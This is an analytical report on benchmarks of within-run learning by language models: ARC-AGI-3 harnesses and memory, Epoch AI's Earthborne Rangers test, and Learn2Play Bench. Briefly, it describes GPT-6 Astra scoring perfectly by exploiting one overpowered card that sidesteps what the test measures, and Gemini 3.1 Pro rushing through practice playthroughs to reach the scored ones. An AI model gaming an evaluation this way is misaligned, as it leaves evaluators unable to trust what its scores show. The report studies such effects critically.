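The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% comes mostly from differences in the models' training. It is not itself learning within a run, because each model began every game with empty notes. Training may have improved several abilities at once. A better model might guess the goal correctly from the first screen, need fewer moves to find a rule, keep better notes, or find shorter routes once it knows the rules. All of these raise RHAE, but only finding rules and keeping notes on them count as learning from the game.

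Comparing Astra's reasoning settings helps separate them a little, because the weights and harness stay the same and only the amount of thinking before each reply changes. Astra scored 17.5% on the low setting and 62.7% on the maximum, so more reasoning over the same kind of record makes a very large difference. With reasoning off it scored 35.2%, more than on the low setting, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward. Keeping more of the record also matters, since Astra scored close to 100% in the harness that preserves its private reasoning.

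Later levels should be better evidence of learning than early ones, because they build on mechanics the player has already met. A model could in principle work out every rule again on each level, but the extra moves would lower its score. Suppose level 4 adds a fourth mechanic, each mechanic takes eight moves to discover, and the level then takes 40 moves to complete. A player who remembers the first three mechanics needs 8 + 40 = 48 moves. One who has forgotten them needs 32 + 40 = 72. If the human baseline is 48, the second player's level score is (48/72)², or 44%. High scores on late levels therefore suggest that a model carries rules over, unless it explores in far fewer moves than people do.

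Astra may rediscover several rules on each level and still beat people. With its provider's memory features, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves on average. People waste moves on clumsy routes as well as on exploration, so a model that plans well could spend moves relearning rules and still use fewer overall. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people to solve games, but found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand the mechanics. Level scores therefore mostly reflect whether a model understood the game and give little information about when it did.

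The comparison with people also gets harder as a game goes on. Only three of the thirteen people who tried su15 finished all nine levels, so the baseline for the last level comes from those three. If the people who get furthest are also the most efficient, a model that keeps a constant ratio to the baseline is improving relative to the original thirteen.

The content of the notes is more direct evidence, though not proof. Astra's note that a click on cell (59,11) lengthens mechanism 14 in s5i5 looks like something it discovered during the run, and its plans depend on it. But s5i5 is a public game, and ARC Prize published step-by-step human replays of the public games months before Astra's release, so the training data may have included them. The semi-private games have no such public record. Unless they leaked, a score of 62.7% on them is hard to explain if Astra didn't work out what the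 controls do during the run. That counts as within-run learning, even if it resembles finding out what the buttons on an unfamiliar machine do. Opus 4.7 also learned such facts, and knew what both keys did in cd82 by the sixth step, but it still failed. This evidence suggests that between spring and September models improved mostly at using their observations, which in a frozen model is a matter of reasoning.

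ARC Prize could also measure how much the earlier levels contribute. It could start a fresh copy of Astra on level 5 and compare how many moves it needs with the number needed by a copy that had played levels 1 to 4. Because each level starts from a fixed position, the fresh copy wouldn't lose its place in the game, as a model does when its history is wiped halfway through a NetHack dungeon. If the fresh copy needed as few moves as the experienced one, the earlier levels would have taught Astra nothing that it couldn't work out again during level 5.

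## How memory and tools change ARC-AGI-3 results

ARC Prize has run a rougher version of the comparison between an experienced copy of Astra and a fresh one. It tested the model on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses that keep different amounts of the run's history. The weights were the same, but the scores differed by as much as 80 points, and the model played better when the harness kept more. Within-run learning belongs to the model and harness together, so both scores are valid measurements of different systems. How much of the improvement should be attributed to the harness depends on whether it only keeps what the model found out or also supplies something the model never had.

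### What each harness keeps

In both harnesses, the model begins a turn by receiving the current frame, reasoning in private and writing a reply that names an action. In the Standard harness, the visible reply is the only part of the model's thinking kept for later turns. Suppose that on turn 20 the model rules out three explanations of a tile, decides that it opens a door, and replies "tile opens door". On turn 21 it has that reply but not the reasoning behind it, so it may well test the rejected explanations again.

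In the Provider Adapter harness, the provider saves the model's private reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read and returns it with the next request, so the model keeps its reasoning from one turn to the next. When the conversation grows too long, compaction shortens the older part. ARC Prize says the adapter adds no advice about the games.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
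|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter runs cost $118,000 in total, about half the $240,000 for the other harness. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. OpenAI had seen the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned less before each action once it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

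Unless some private games are far longer than the public ones, Astra must have finished every level of every game in the run that scored 99.9%. Missing only the last level of a ten-level game would lose 10/55, or 18%, of that game's score. That would take 0.33 points off the average over 55 games, more than the 0.1 points the run lost in total.

### Is lost information the bottleneck?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. In the Standard harness, raising reasoning from low to maximum added 45 points. With the adapter, the best and worst settings were only 3.2 points apart, less than two games' worth. This strongly suggests that losing information between turns was Astra's main limitation in the Standard harness. It doesn't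 show that reasoning is unimportant when memory is good, because scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

With reasoning off, the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though the adapter should have had little or no hidden reasoning to save. Most of that gain therefore probably came from compaction, or from some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the conversation. At least in this setting, keeping some trace of old observations and replies seems to have mattered more than keeping hidden reasoning.

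The Standard harness in effect erases part of what the model has gathered during the run. Since the weights and games were the same, a gap of 36 to 80 points between the harnesses means that Astra's play depended heavily on information from earlier in the run. Some of that information was about rules it had discovered. But the hidden reasoning also contains half-finished plans, and a model that has to replan its route every turn loses moves even if it has forgotten no rule, so the gap doesn't measure learning alone.

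OpenAI's earlier experiment shows that memory isn't the only limit. When GPT-5.6 Sol played the 25 public games with saved reasoning and compaction, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it used a sixth of the output tokens. The gain didn't come from a bigger context window, because the limit was about the same size in both conditions (175,000 characters in one and 175,000 tokens in the other, which is nearly equivalent for these grids). But Sol's score was still far from 100%, and below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored on those games, based on replays. Sol must have had other weaknesses that Astra mostly lacks.

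This is why Constantin's title goes too far. If the harness alone had produced Astra's score, the same two features should have taken Sol much closer to it. Some press comparisons mix conditions, which exaggerates either the effect of the harness or the newer model's advantage. Constantin notes that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which her own outlet had published, involves different harnesses. On the public games, the harness multiplied Sol's score by 2.9. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) gives a factor of about five because it compares Sol's semi-private score of 7.8% with its public score of 38.3%.

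### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize takes this to mean that the model surpassed people by the benchmark's measure.

Beating the baseline means beating the typical successful player, not the best one. The human testers also had a reason to hurry that models don't have. ARC Prize paid them for finishing games, not for saving moves. They could press an unknown key in half a second to see what happened, while deliberating took up session time they could have spent on another game. A model can reason at length before each move without affecting its score. OpenAI says that models don't know how the test scores them, so they, like the testers, had no particular reason to save moves.

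Even with these reservations, halving the number of moves is a striking result. A player that explored inefficiently could hardly do it, however well it planned afterwards.

### A harness that worked on one game and failed on another

Before launch, ARC Prize studied whether better software could make up for weaker models. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses and let them work with three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers couldn't see at the time. One of the harnesses, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35.

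*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. The first is that models can read the frames and use the controls, because otherwise no harness could have taken Opus to 97.1%. That seems right, at least for tr87. The second is that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over from games its designers have seen to games they haven't. The example supports this poorly, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers worked with. Taken alone, the two scores show that the harness helped enormously on one game that was new to its designers and not at all on another.

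A later result makes the failure on bp35 look more like a limit of the model than of the approach. The Duke team went on to build PRO-LONG, the searchable log that also raised scores in NetHack. With this harness, Claude Fable 5, a stronger model from mid-2026, averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games when Fox and colleagues counted the better of up to two runs per game. That average is 65 points short of a perfect total across all the games, so Fable 5 scored at least about 35% on bp35. The game was still hard, since a run cost $298 and most people who tried it had also failed to finish.

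### Letting the model search its own past

In ARC-AGI-3, each entry in PRO-LONG's log holds the move's number, the level, the score, the agent's short plan, the move and the resulting board. The harness never shortens or deletes an entry. The agent may submit up to 20 moves at a time. In one run of the game s5i5, Fable 5 wrote a simulator, replayed the logged moves through it, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule it had misunderstood.

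Fox and colleagues tested agents that had the same tools but no log, as they did in NetHack. All the agents played the public games with at most 500 moves per game. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. On average across the three models, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, the log added 18 percentage points.

Opus 4.6 is the clearest case because it was released before the full benchmark and so is unlikely to have trained on most of the public games. It scored 42.4% with the log, compared with 0.5% on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's basic harness. The two sets of games differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

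Even the agents without a log did far better than the official scores suggest. In cd82, the painting game that neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 understood in ARC Prize's replays, GPT-5.5 performed strongly with or without the log. Fox and colleagues explain that the current board shows most of what a player needs to know. Codex, which ran GPT-5.5 here, also saves the model's reasoning between turns. The result supports the suspicion that GPT-5.5 wavered in those replays partly because ARC Prize's harness had discarded its reasoning.

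The log helped most in games where the board hides something. In m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log, compared with an average of 34.2% without it. The agent wrote its own model of the game's rules and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. No person would plan that way in their head, so this score reflects computing power as well as learning.

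Fox and colleagues then changed which tools GPT-5.5 could use on the log:

| Tools available | Score |
|---|---|
| Read the log | 23.1% |
| Also search it for text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with every tool and no log. A complete record is of little use to a model that can't compute with it, probably because a log of boards grows far too long to read (one ran to more than 320,000 lines). Letting the agent write files added 2.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Erasing the agent's own files after every call lowered its score from 41.2% to 40.7% with the log and from 24.0% to 19.9% without it. Without the log, the agent had to decide in advance what would matter later.

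Context size mattered surprisingly little when the agent had a log. Fox and colleagues made Codex compact its context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, leaving room for roughly 15 boards. The agent with the log scored 44.3%, slightly more than before but within the noise, while the agent without one got steadily worse as its context shrank. A model with a short context can play well if it can look up earlier information, but without a log it can't recover what compaction leaves out.

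### Six roles and a program of the game

Sarafian and colleagues give the model much more structure. Their approach, workspace optimization, treats the files around a frozen model as the thing to train. Their harness, DreamTeam, divides the work among six language model instances. The Observer turns the screen into a list of objects. The Simulator writes a program that predicts what each move will do. One explorer proposes strategies, another proposes experiments, the Critic reports mistakes, and the Team Leader chooses the move.

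Before each move, the Simulator's program predicts the result. If the prediction is wrong, the harness passes the error to the role responsible for that part of the program. That role repairs it, and the harness checks the repair against earlier moves. On level 1 of the game tu93, the program predicted that an obstacle would block the player, but the player died. The Simulator changed the rule to make touching the obstacle lethal, and the team then found a way around it. This is a clear case of learning within a run, because a single death changed the system's later predictions.

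DreamTeam averaged 38.4% over two runs of the public games. Arcgentica, a Symbolica AI harness in which one model directs several specialised helpers, scored 36% in its single published run. DreamTeam also used 31% fewer moves, 444 per game against 643. Part of this reduction comes from using fewer moves on hopeless levels. On the 85 levels that both systems completed in every run, DreamTeam used 14.5% fewer moves.

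The claim that DreamTeam beat Arcgentica is shaky. Fox and colleagues rescored Arcgentica's run under the current scoring rules and got 39.0%. Sarafian and colleagues probably already used those rules for DreamTeam, in which case it has no lead. Arcgentica also ran on Opus 4.6 alone, while two of DreamTeam's six roles used GPT-5.5. DreamTeam's elaborate design doesn't clearly justify its token use either. It read about 690,000 tokens per move, or some 300 million per game, compared with 46 million per game for GPT-5.5 with PRO-LONG, which scored slightly higher.

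Sarafian and colleagues also compared DreamTeam with a hypothetical player at the human baseline who has made the same number of moves. DreamTeam was ahead for about the first five hours and behind for the rest of the 24-hour limit. They think this is because people can reuse a mechanic on the next level with almost no extra effort, while DreamTeam rebuilds part of its program each time. If they are right, the system learns well within a level but carries less of what it learned to the next one, although later levels are also harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

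Agents may not need to write an explicit program of the game. NVIDIA says that its AVO agent plays the game directly instead of building such a program, and that it reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. NVIDIA is describing its own product, but its account fits with PRO-LONG, whose instructions are about 30 lines long and don't tell the model to build anything. Rodionov's harness does tell the model to build a program, and its prompt is around 600 lines long. With GPT-5.5, Rodionov's harness scored 45.1%, about four points more than PRO-LONG, at 5.8 times the token cost.

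### Which test is fair?

ARC Prize aims to test people and models with the same procedure, so that nobody has extra information or strategy. It believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its visible notes, and it values the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface. OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to rely on their saved reasoning, and that customers use them that way, so a test without that reasoning measures an unusual configuration.

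ARC Prize's own principle supports OpenAI's side of this argument when models are compared with people. The human testers had no scratch pad and no code, but they remembered their thoughts from one key press to the next. They didn't have to write a sentence after every move and then forget everything else. A person with severe amnesia who played from a notebook would probably also score badly, and the score would be weak evidence of how well that person reasons. Saved reasoning gives a model the memory of earlier thoughts that people already have, although it also lets the model consult exact records that a person would remember only vaguely.

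ARC Prize's case is stronger for comparing companies. An adapter score measures a model together with its provider's memory service, so a rival's lower score could be due to either one. Outsiders can also check what a model had worked out by reading its visible notes, which they can't do with encoded reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both conditions, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses separately.

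Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers. This is only partly true. OpenAI's features work with OpenAI's models, but any developer can use them through its public service, the code for both of ARC Prize's harnesses is open, and the testing policy allows features from any provider. The article also reports a complaint that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. Saving reasoning and compacting a conversation aren't prompts, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT, where they weren't designed for puzzle games.

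ARC Prize seems to have foreseen this in its launch paper, which predicted that companies would build the most general ideas from outside harnesses into their own services, as they did with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting trick. ARC Prize wanted to exclude harnesses that contain human strategies for these particular games, and the adapter doesn't appear to contain any.

The human testers had nothing comparable to a harness with code. ARC Prize says Astra's results with PRO-LONG reflect the model and its tools together. PRO-LONG's prompt also tells the agent that most games have a timer or a limited number of steps, names the keys as directions, and suggests looking for walls, goals and a player. People in the testing centre had to notice the timers themselves. The hints can't explain the 18 points the log added, because agents without the log got the same hints. But the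 hints do make it unfair to read a PRO-LONG score as a percentage of human performance.

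## Does play improve with practice?

An ARC-AGI-3 run gives a model one pass through each game, so researchers have to infer how much it learned from its notes and its play on later levels. Earthborne Rangers and Learn2Play Bench allow a more direct check, because a model plays the same game many times within one run and researchers can see whether its scores rise. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that practice had not helped the models it had tried. By October it was reporting gains, and Li and colleagues had found gains in all eleven models they compared.

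### A game in which cards are also health and time

In Earthborne Rangers the player travels through a wilderness, deals with animals and obstacles, and completes missions. Epoch AI uses only the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25, and these take an experienced person two to four hours. In each playthrough the model can achieve up to 21 objectives, made up of completed missions, unlocked rewards and notable events. The model doesn't get the list, so it has to find out what counts by playing.

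A run normally has ten playthroughs, and the score is the better of the last two. The harness usually compacts the context at 250,000 tokens. The prompt encourages the model to take notes, which are its only way to keep specific facts through compaction.

Much of the skill lies in managing fatigue, the game's version of damage. The player starts with a deck of 24 cards, and fatigue moves cards from the top of the deck to a separate pile. When the deck runs out, the day ends. If f is the average number of cards lost to fatigue per round, the figures that Epoch AI published fit the formula

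rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

which suggests that a player also uses up about one card per round in the normal course of play.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

A model that halved its fatigue would get nearly 12 rounds a day instead of 7.7. Expert players do this by neutralising threats with little fatigue before pursuing objectives, whereas the models often rushed at objectives and left cards unused.

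### Flat scores in July

For its first report, Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play the opening up to 30 times in a row. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had reached, though they probably did better on their first playthroughs than many beginners would. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored their older counterparts, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. Epoch had one to three runs per model at that point and called its estimates noisy, so it could have missed a gain of one objective but would probably have noticed a gain of five.

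The models experimented less than they could have. Players choose from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 broad kinds of deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. In a run of 30 playthroughs, 24 are for practice, enough to try three quarters of the kinds once each. But every model used a single kind in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some used one kind in all of them. Newer models did not explore more. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

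To see whether the models could carry out a good strategy they hadn't found themselves, the institute gave them a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. Models with the guide completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than models with ten playthroughs and their own notes. Epoch AI considered this a modest gain from something close to an answer key, and it suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the strategy. The institute's later, step-by-step guide had a larger effect, so part of the trouble was evidently that general advice is hard to turn into moves.

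The harness mattered about as much as the first guide. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the limit of each model's context window. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (about 2.8 objectives) and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A difference of two or three objectives between two models can thus come from a setting unrelated to the game.

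### Astra and the overpowered card

GPT-6 Astra broke the pattern in September. According to Epoch AI's page of reports by Benjamin Ou, a researcher who works on the test, Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting a single card. The card lets a player bypass much of the fatigue management and careful travel that the test is supposed to measure. The best human player had also relied on it, while earlier models had played it but never used it to its potential.

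On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card and deleted it from the reference material because it wanted to measure learning more broadly than "whether a model can figure out 'one weird trick'". It reran several strong models without the card and found no significant change in their scores, so it left the older results on the leaderboard, but it replaced those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Astra's published score also comes from a run without the card.

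Whether the jump was learning depends on how Astra found out what the card could do. The models can look up every card from the first playthrough, so Astra might have spotted the trick by reading, before making a move, which would be first-attempt skill. If Astra instead tried the card, saw how far it got and built its next deck around it, the jump was the most valuable kind of within-run learning. A score from the last two playthroughs doesn't show which happened. The ban makes scores a better measure of everyday play, but it also removes the most useful discovery a player could make in this game.

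For comparison, between mid-July and mid-August Epoch AI paid 15 people from its designers' personal and professional circles $30 an hour, for up to 60 hours, to play through a text interface on the same game engine. Their experience with games, and with this one, varied. Anyone who reached 10 objectives earned a 25% bonus for doing "better than AI", and anyone who reached 15 earned 50%, so in July the institute evidently thought the models could not reach 10. Two players dropped out early, and the best of the other 13 completed all 21 objectives.

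Since Astra's release, leading models have on average scored above the median recruit and have occasionally matched the best one. The recruits were thirteen acquaintances of the designers, a small and unusual sample, but the institute had set its bonus threshold only two months earlier.

### Learning scores in October

The ablated learning score is meant to rule out the possibility that high scores come from models that start out better. At the end of July, these scores were indistinguishable from zero or negative, which confirmed the first report with a better method and more runs. In October, Epoch AI reported that, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained between 2 and 3.

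Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives is almost a quarter of the scale. With the standard error of about 1.9 from the earlier illustration, that gain would be 2.6 standard errors from zero. Gains of 2 to 3 objectives would be 1.1 to 1.6 standard errors from zero, too little to establish learning for any one of those models. Chance is a less likely explanation because several models gained similar amounts. However, the institute now tests models with and without the card, and alone or with helpers, and the best result from several settings tends to overstate performance. It also analyses its learning experiments internally and no longer publishes the curves, so outsiders can't see how the five-objective gain built up.

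More practice doesn't seem to add much. The institute stopped doing 18-playthrough runs in September because they were expensive and consistently showed no further effect. It had also seen models repeatedly try the same strategies. It built a second harness in which a head agent can send up to four helpers to play separate games at the same time.

#### What the auditors criticised

Generality Labs, which audited the game, called it "extremely well constructed" but doubted its value as a test of learning. It judged that the test "may measure continual learning" but didn't bring out what the models could do. The agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed in late August.

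They suggested that the harness should make models reorganise their notes regularly, warn them before each compaction, and compact only between stages of the game. They also wanted every model to use the same compaction method. Epoch AI declined these changes. It regards organising notes and coping with compaction as abilities worth measuring, and it wants to test each model with its provider's own compaction because customers would use it that way. It concedes that the test probably doesn't show the most that models can learn.

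The two sides want to measure different things. A harness that forces a model to tidy its notes would show how much the model can learn when someone else manages its memory, while the current one shows how much it learns when left to itself. The auditors' criticism considerably weakens the July result as evidence about all frozen models, because a null result from a harness that hinders learning is weak evidence about models in a better one. It weakens the October result much less, because those models learned despite the obstacles. The institute has also seen more capable models take better notes.

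The test changed between July and October. Besides the ban and the bug fix, the institute rewrote the prompt in August to state more clearly that the model must discover the 21 objectives itself. These changes apply to both the short and long runs, so most of their effect should cancel out. But a model that understands it has to search for objectives may benefit more from eight free playthroughs than one that doesn't.

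### Twenty games with hidden rules

In Learn2Play Bench, the player has to find the rules as well as a strategy. In Haunted Inn, it assigns guests to rooms without knowing which combinations are taboo. In GemForge, it combines ingredients into increasingly valuable gems, and in Model Auditor, it probes an unknown machine until it can predict the outputs.

Li and colleagues ran eleven models in the same harness, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that can run programs and keep files. The five hardest games allow ten playthroughs and the other fifteen allow five, and each group counts for half of the total score. In the table, the peak is the best score in a run, averaged over three runs, and the mean is the average score across all playthroughs.

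| Player | Peak | Mean | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
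| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Opus 5.5 has the highest peak and mean. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, but its gain was only 2.2 points larger than Opus 5.5's, too little to mean much. Gains ranged from 9.2 to 25.2 points when models had memory between playthroughs. The three models that Li and colleagues also ran without that memory changed by −5.1, −0.1 and +0.3 points. This is strong evidence that frozen models learn rules during a run and use them later in it.

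#### The harness again

Opus 5's peak score rose from 74.5 in OpenCode to 81.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and its learning gain rose from 21.3 to 27.1. GPT-5.6 Sol improved even more with OpenAI's Codex, from 57.0 to 74.3 on peak score and from 14.5 to 22.2 on gain. Li and colleagues attribute these improvements to companies training their models on their own harnesses and fitting the harnesses to the models. Sol's low place in the table therefore reflects a poor match with OpenCode as well as weaker learning.

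Epoch AI had tried Claude Code and Codex in a few informal experiments with Earthborne Rangers and seen no significant improvement. This is probably partly because Earthborne Rangers, a game of cards, animals and weather, offers less opportunity to improve by writing code than Model Auditor does. In Model Auditor, Opus 5 wrote a program in its fourth playthrough to search for the machine's hidden coefficients, added an algebraic check in the fifth, and scored 100 both times.

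A flexible harness doesn't suit every model. GPT-5 Mini peaked at 34.0 in OpenCode but at 48.7 in a plain harness that wiped its memory after every playthrough. It learned more in OpenCode but started from a much lower score. This is an exception to the paper's general claim that, for the same model, OpenCode beats the other ways of keeping experience.

### Complete records or written lessons

Li and colleagues also compared six methods for deciding what carries over to the next playthrough. The simplest keeps nothing. The raw-history method puts the full record of earlier playthroughs into the prompt and drops the oldest playthroughs only when the prompt runs out of space. Reflexion has the model write short lessons after each playthrough, and ReasoningBank collects reusable pieces of reasoning from successes and failures. Agent Workflow Memory saves action sequences from successful playthroughs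 only. EvoTest rewrites the agent's prompt and a small program that extracts the game's state.

| What carries over | Kimi K3: peak | gain | Opus 5: peak | gain | GPT-5 Mini: peak | gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | +0.3 | 53.4 | −5.1 | 48.7 | −0.1 |
| Raw history | 63.3 | +16.9 | 60.9 | +11.4 | 48.7 | +5.9 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | +14.8 | 64.8 | +11.6 | 53.5 | +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | +8.3 | 60.2 | +12.3 | 51.9 | −0.4 |
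| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | +4.8 | 50.7 | +0.7 | 47.0 | −2.9 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | +1.8 | 66.1 | +9.4 | 47.5 | +7.4 |

With Kimi K3, the raw history gave the highest peak and the largest gain, probably because it includes the evidence that a lesson leaves out. In one GemForge run, Opus 5 with EvoTest combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. By the fifth playthrough, its prompt included a rule against trying any combination of second- or third-tier gems, though it had tested almost none of those combinations. Its scores went 46, 81, 83, 83, 83. With the raw history, the model could have seen that the rule was based on a single failure.

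The results for Opus 5 are less clear. EvoTest gave it the highest peak despite that mistake, and three ways of remembering produced gains within a point of each other. Li and colleagues don't explain why the models differ, and they warn that the GemForge case doesn't prove that summarising caused the overall difference. Plausibly, a stronger model draws fewer false lessons, so it loses less by summarising and avoids working out the same strategy again each time. The differences could also be noise. Raw history has a slim lead in average gain over the three models, with 11.4 points against 10.0 for Reflexion.

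Agent Workflow Memory barely helped any model, probably because it learns only from successes, which are rare early on in games with hidden rules. With Kimi K3, EvoTest had the same mean score as the raw history (48.0) but a learning gain of only 1.8, so the agent must have done well from early on and then stayed level. It may have learned most of what it needed in its first playthrough or two, which the learning gain can't detect.

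Unlike these six methods, OpenCode lets the model decide when to look back at old feedback. The model can also calculate or test a plan before it acts. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 both scored higher in OpenCode than with any of the six methods. In ARC-AGI-3, too, a complete log helped most when the agent could search it and run programs on it.

### Learning the rule or learning the instance

An agent that gets better at a repeated game may have understood its rules or only memorised what worked. Li and colleagues ran a control on the ten games whose instances normally change, repeating the same instance ten times, and compared how fast scores rose with and without the change, in points per playthrough.

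| Model and harness | Same instance | Changing instances |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no memory | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the same game repeated, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the game changed. Opus 5's rate fell by about a seventh. In SynergyCorp, the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Most of what Opus 5 learned therefore carried over to new characters and layouts, and that kind of learning would be useful outside a game.

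Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee good play. In one run of Haunted Inn, Opus 5 correctly stated the taboos, then gave each guest the first suitable room and had no safe room left for the last one. In the next playthrough, it saved rooms for guests with few options. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guest list also changed, so the revised plan is better evidence of learning than the score.

### Giving up the search too early

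Models were reluctant to try new decks in Earthborne Rangers, and Opus 5 in OpenCode was similarly reluctant to experiment in GemForge. After one failed attempt, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of the 791 possible points.

Li and colleagues think that people improve more with practice than the agents do. They recruited between 21 and 30 students per game, barred them from using AI or code, and rewarded the highest scores. Among the top three players in each repeating game, consecutive playthroughs were less alike than the agents' (a similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.66). After a drop in score, these players set a new personal best on the next playthrough 33% of the time, while the agents did so 22% of the time.

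The second comparison is weak. It rests on 13 recoveries after 39 setbacks, and the researchers chose the players for their high peaks, which favours people who had a late breakthrough. The agents were also Opus 5 with the six memory methods, not the stronger OpenCode or Claude Code versions. The result that the best humans peak higher than any agent depends on a similar selection. The "best person" is a different person in each game, picked from about 25, and the best of 25 scores on a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. The models' peaks are averages of three runs, with no such selection. Opus 5 in Claude Code came within 2.5 points of the peak of this composite player and beat it on mean score and learning gain. The average student peaked below every model except GPT-5 Mini.

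Still, the best people found strategies that the agents missed, particularly in GemForge, while the agents were better at long sequences of steps and exact calculation. Some people stopped investigating. The two strongest players in Model Auditor ran 40 and 17 tests in their first playthroughs and none in their last.

A hobbyist's ten-room text adventure provides an example of persistent searching by a model. In the game, a crank rotates a room two doors away, and for four months no model finished it. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 did, in 76 moves; a perfect player needs 48. It first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but walked there and saw no change. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock, and while checking that idea it noticed that a passage had opened and worked out what the crank did. This was a single success, one night after the hobbyist had adjusted the harness,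 which required the model to state and revise its hypotheses as it played. The result can't show how much of the success was due to the model rather than the harness.

### Do newer models learn more, or do they start higher?

Li and colleagues' scores give a rough answer. If the middle playthroughs of a run score about halfway between the early and late ones, the early score is the mean minus half the learning gain, and the late score is the mean plus half the gain.

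| Model and harness | Early level | Late level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 43 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 50 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 34 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 44 | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 44 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 42 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 35 | 45 |

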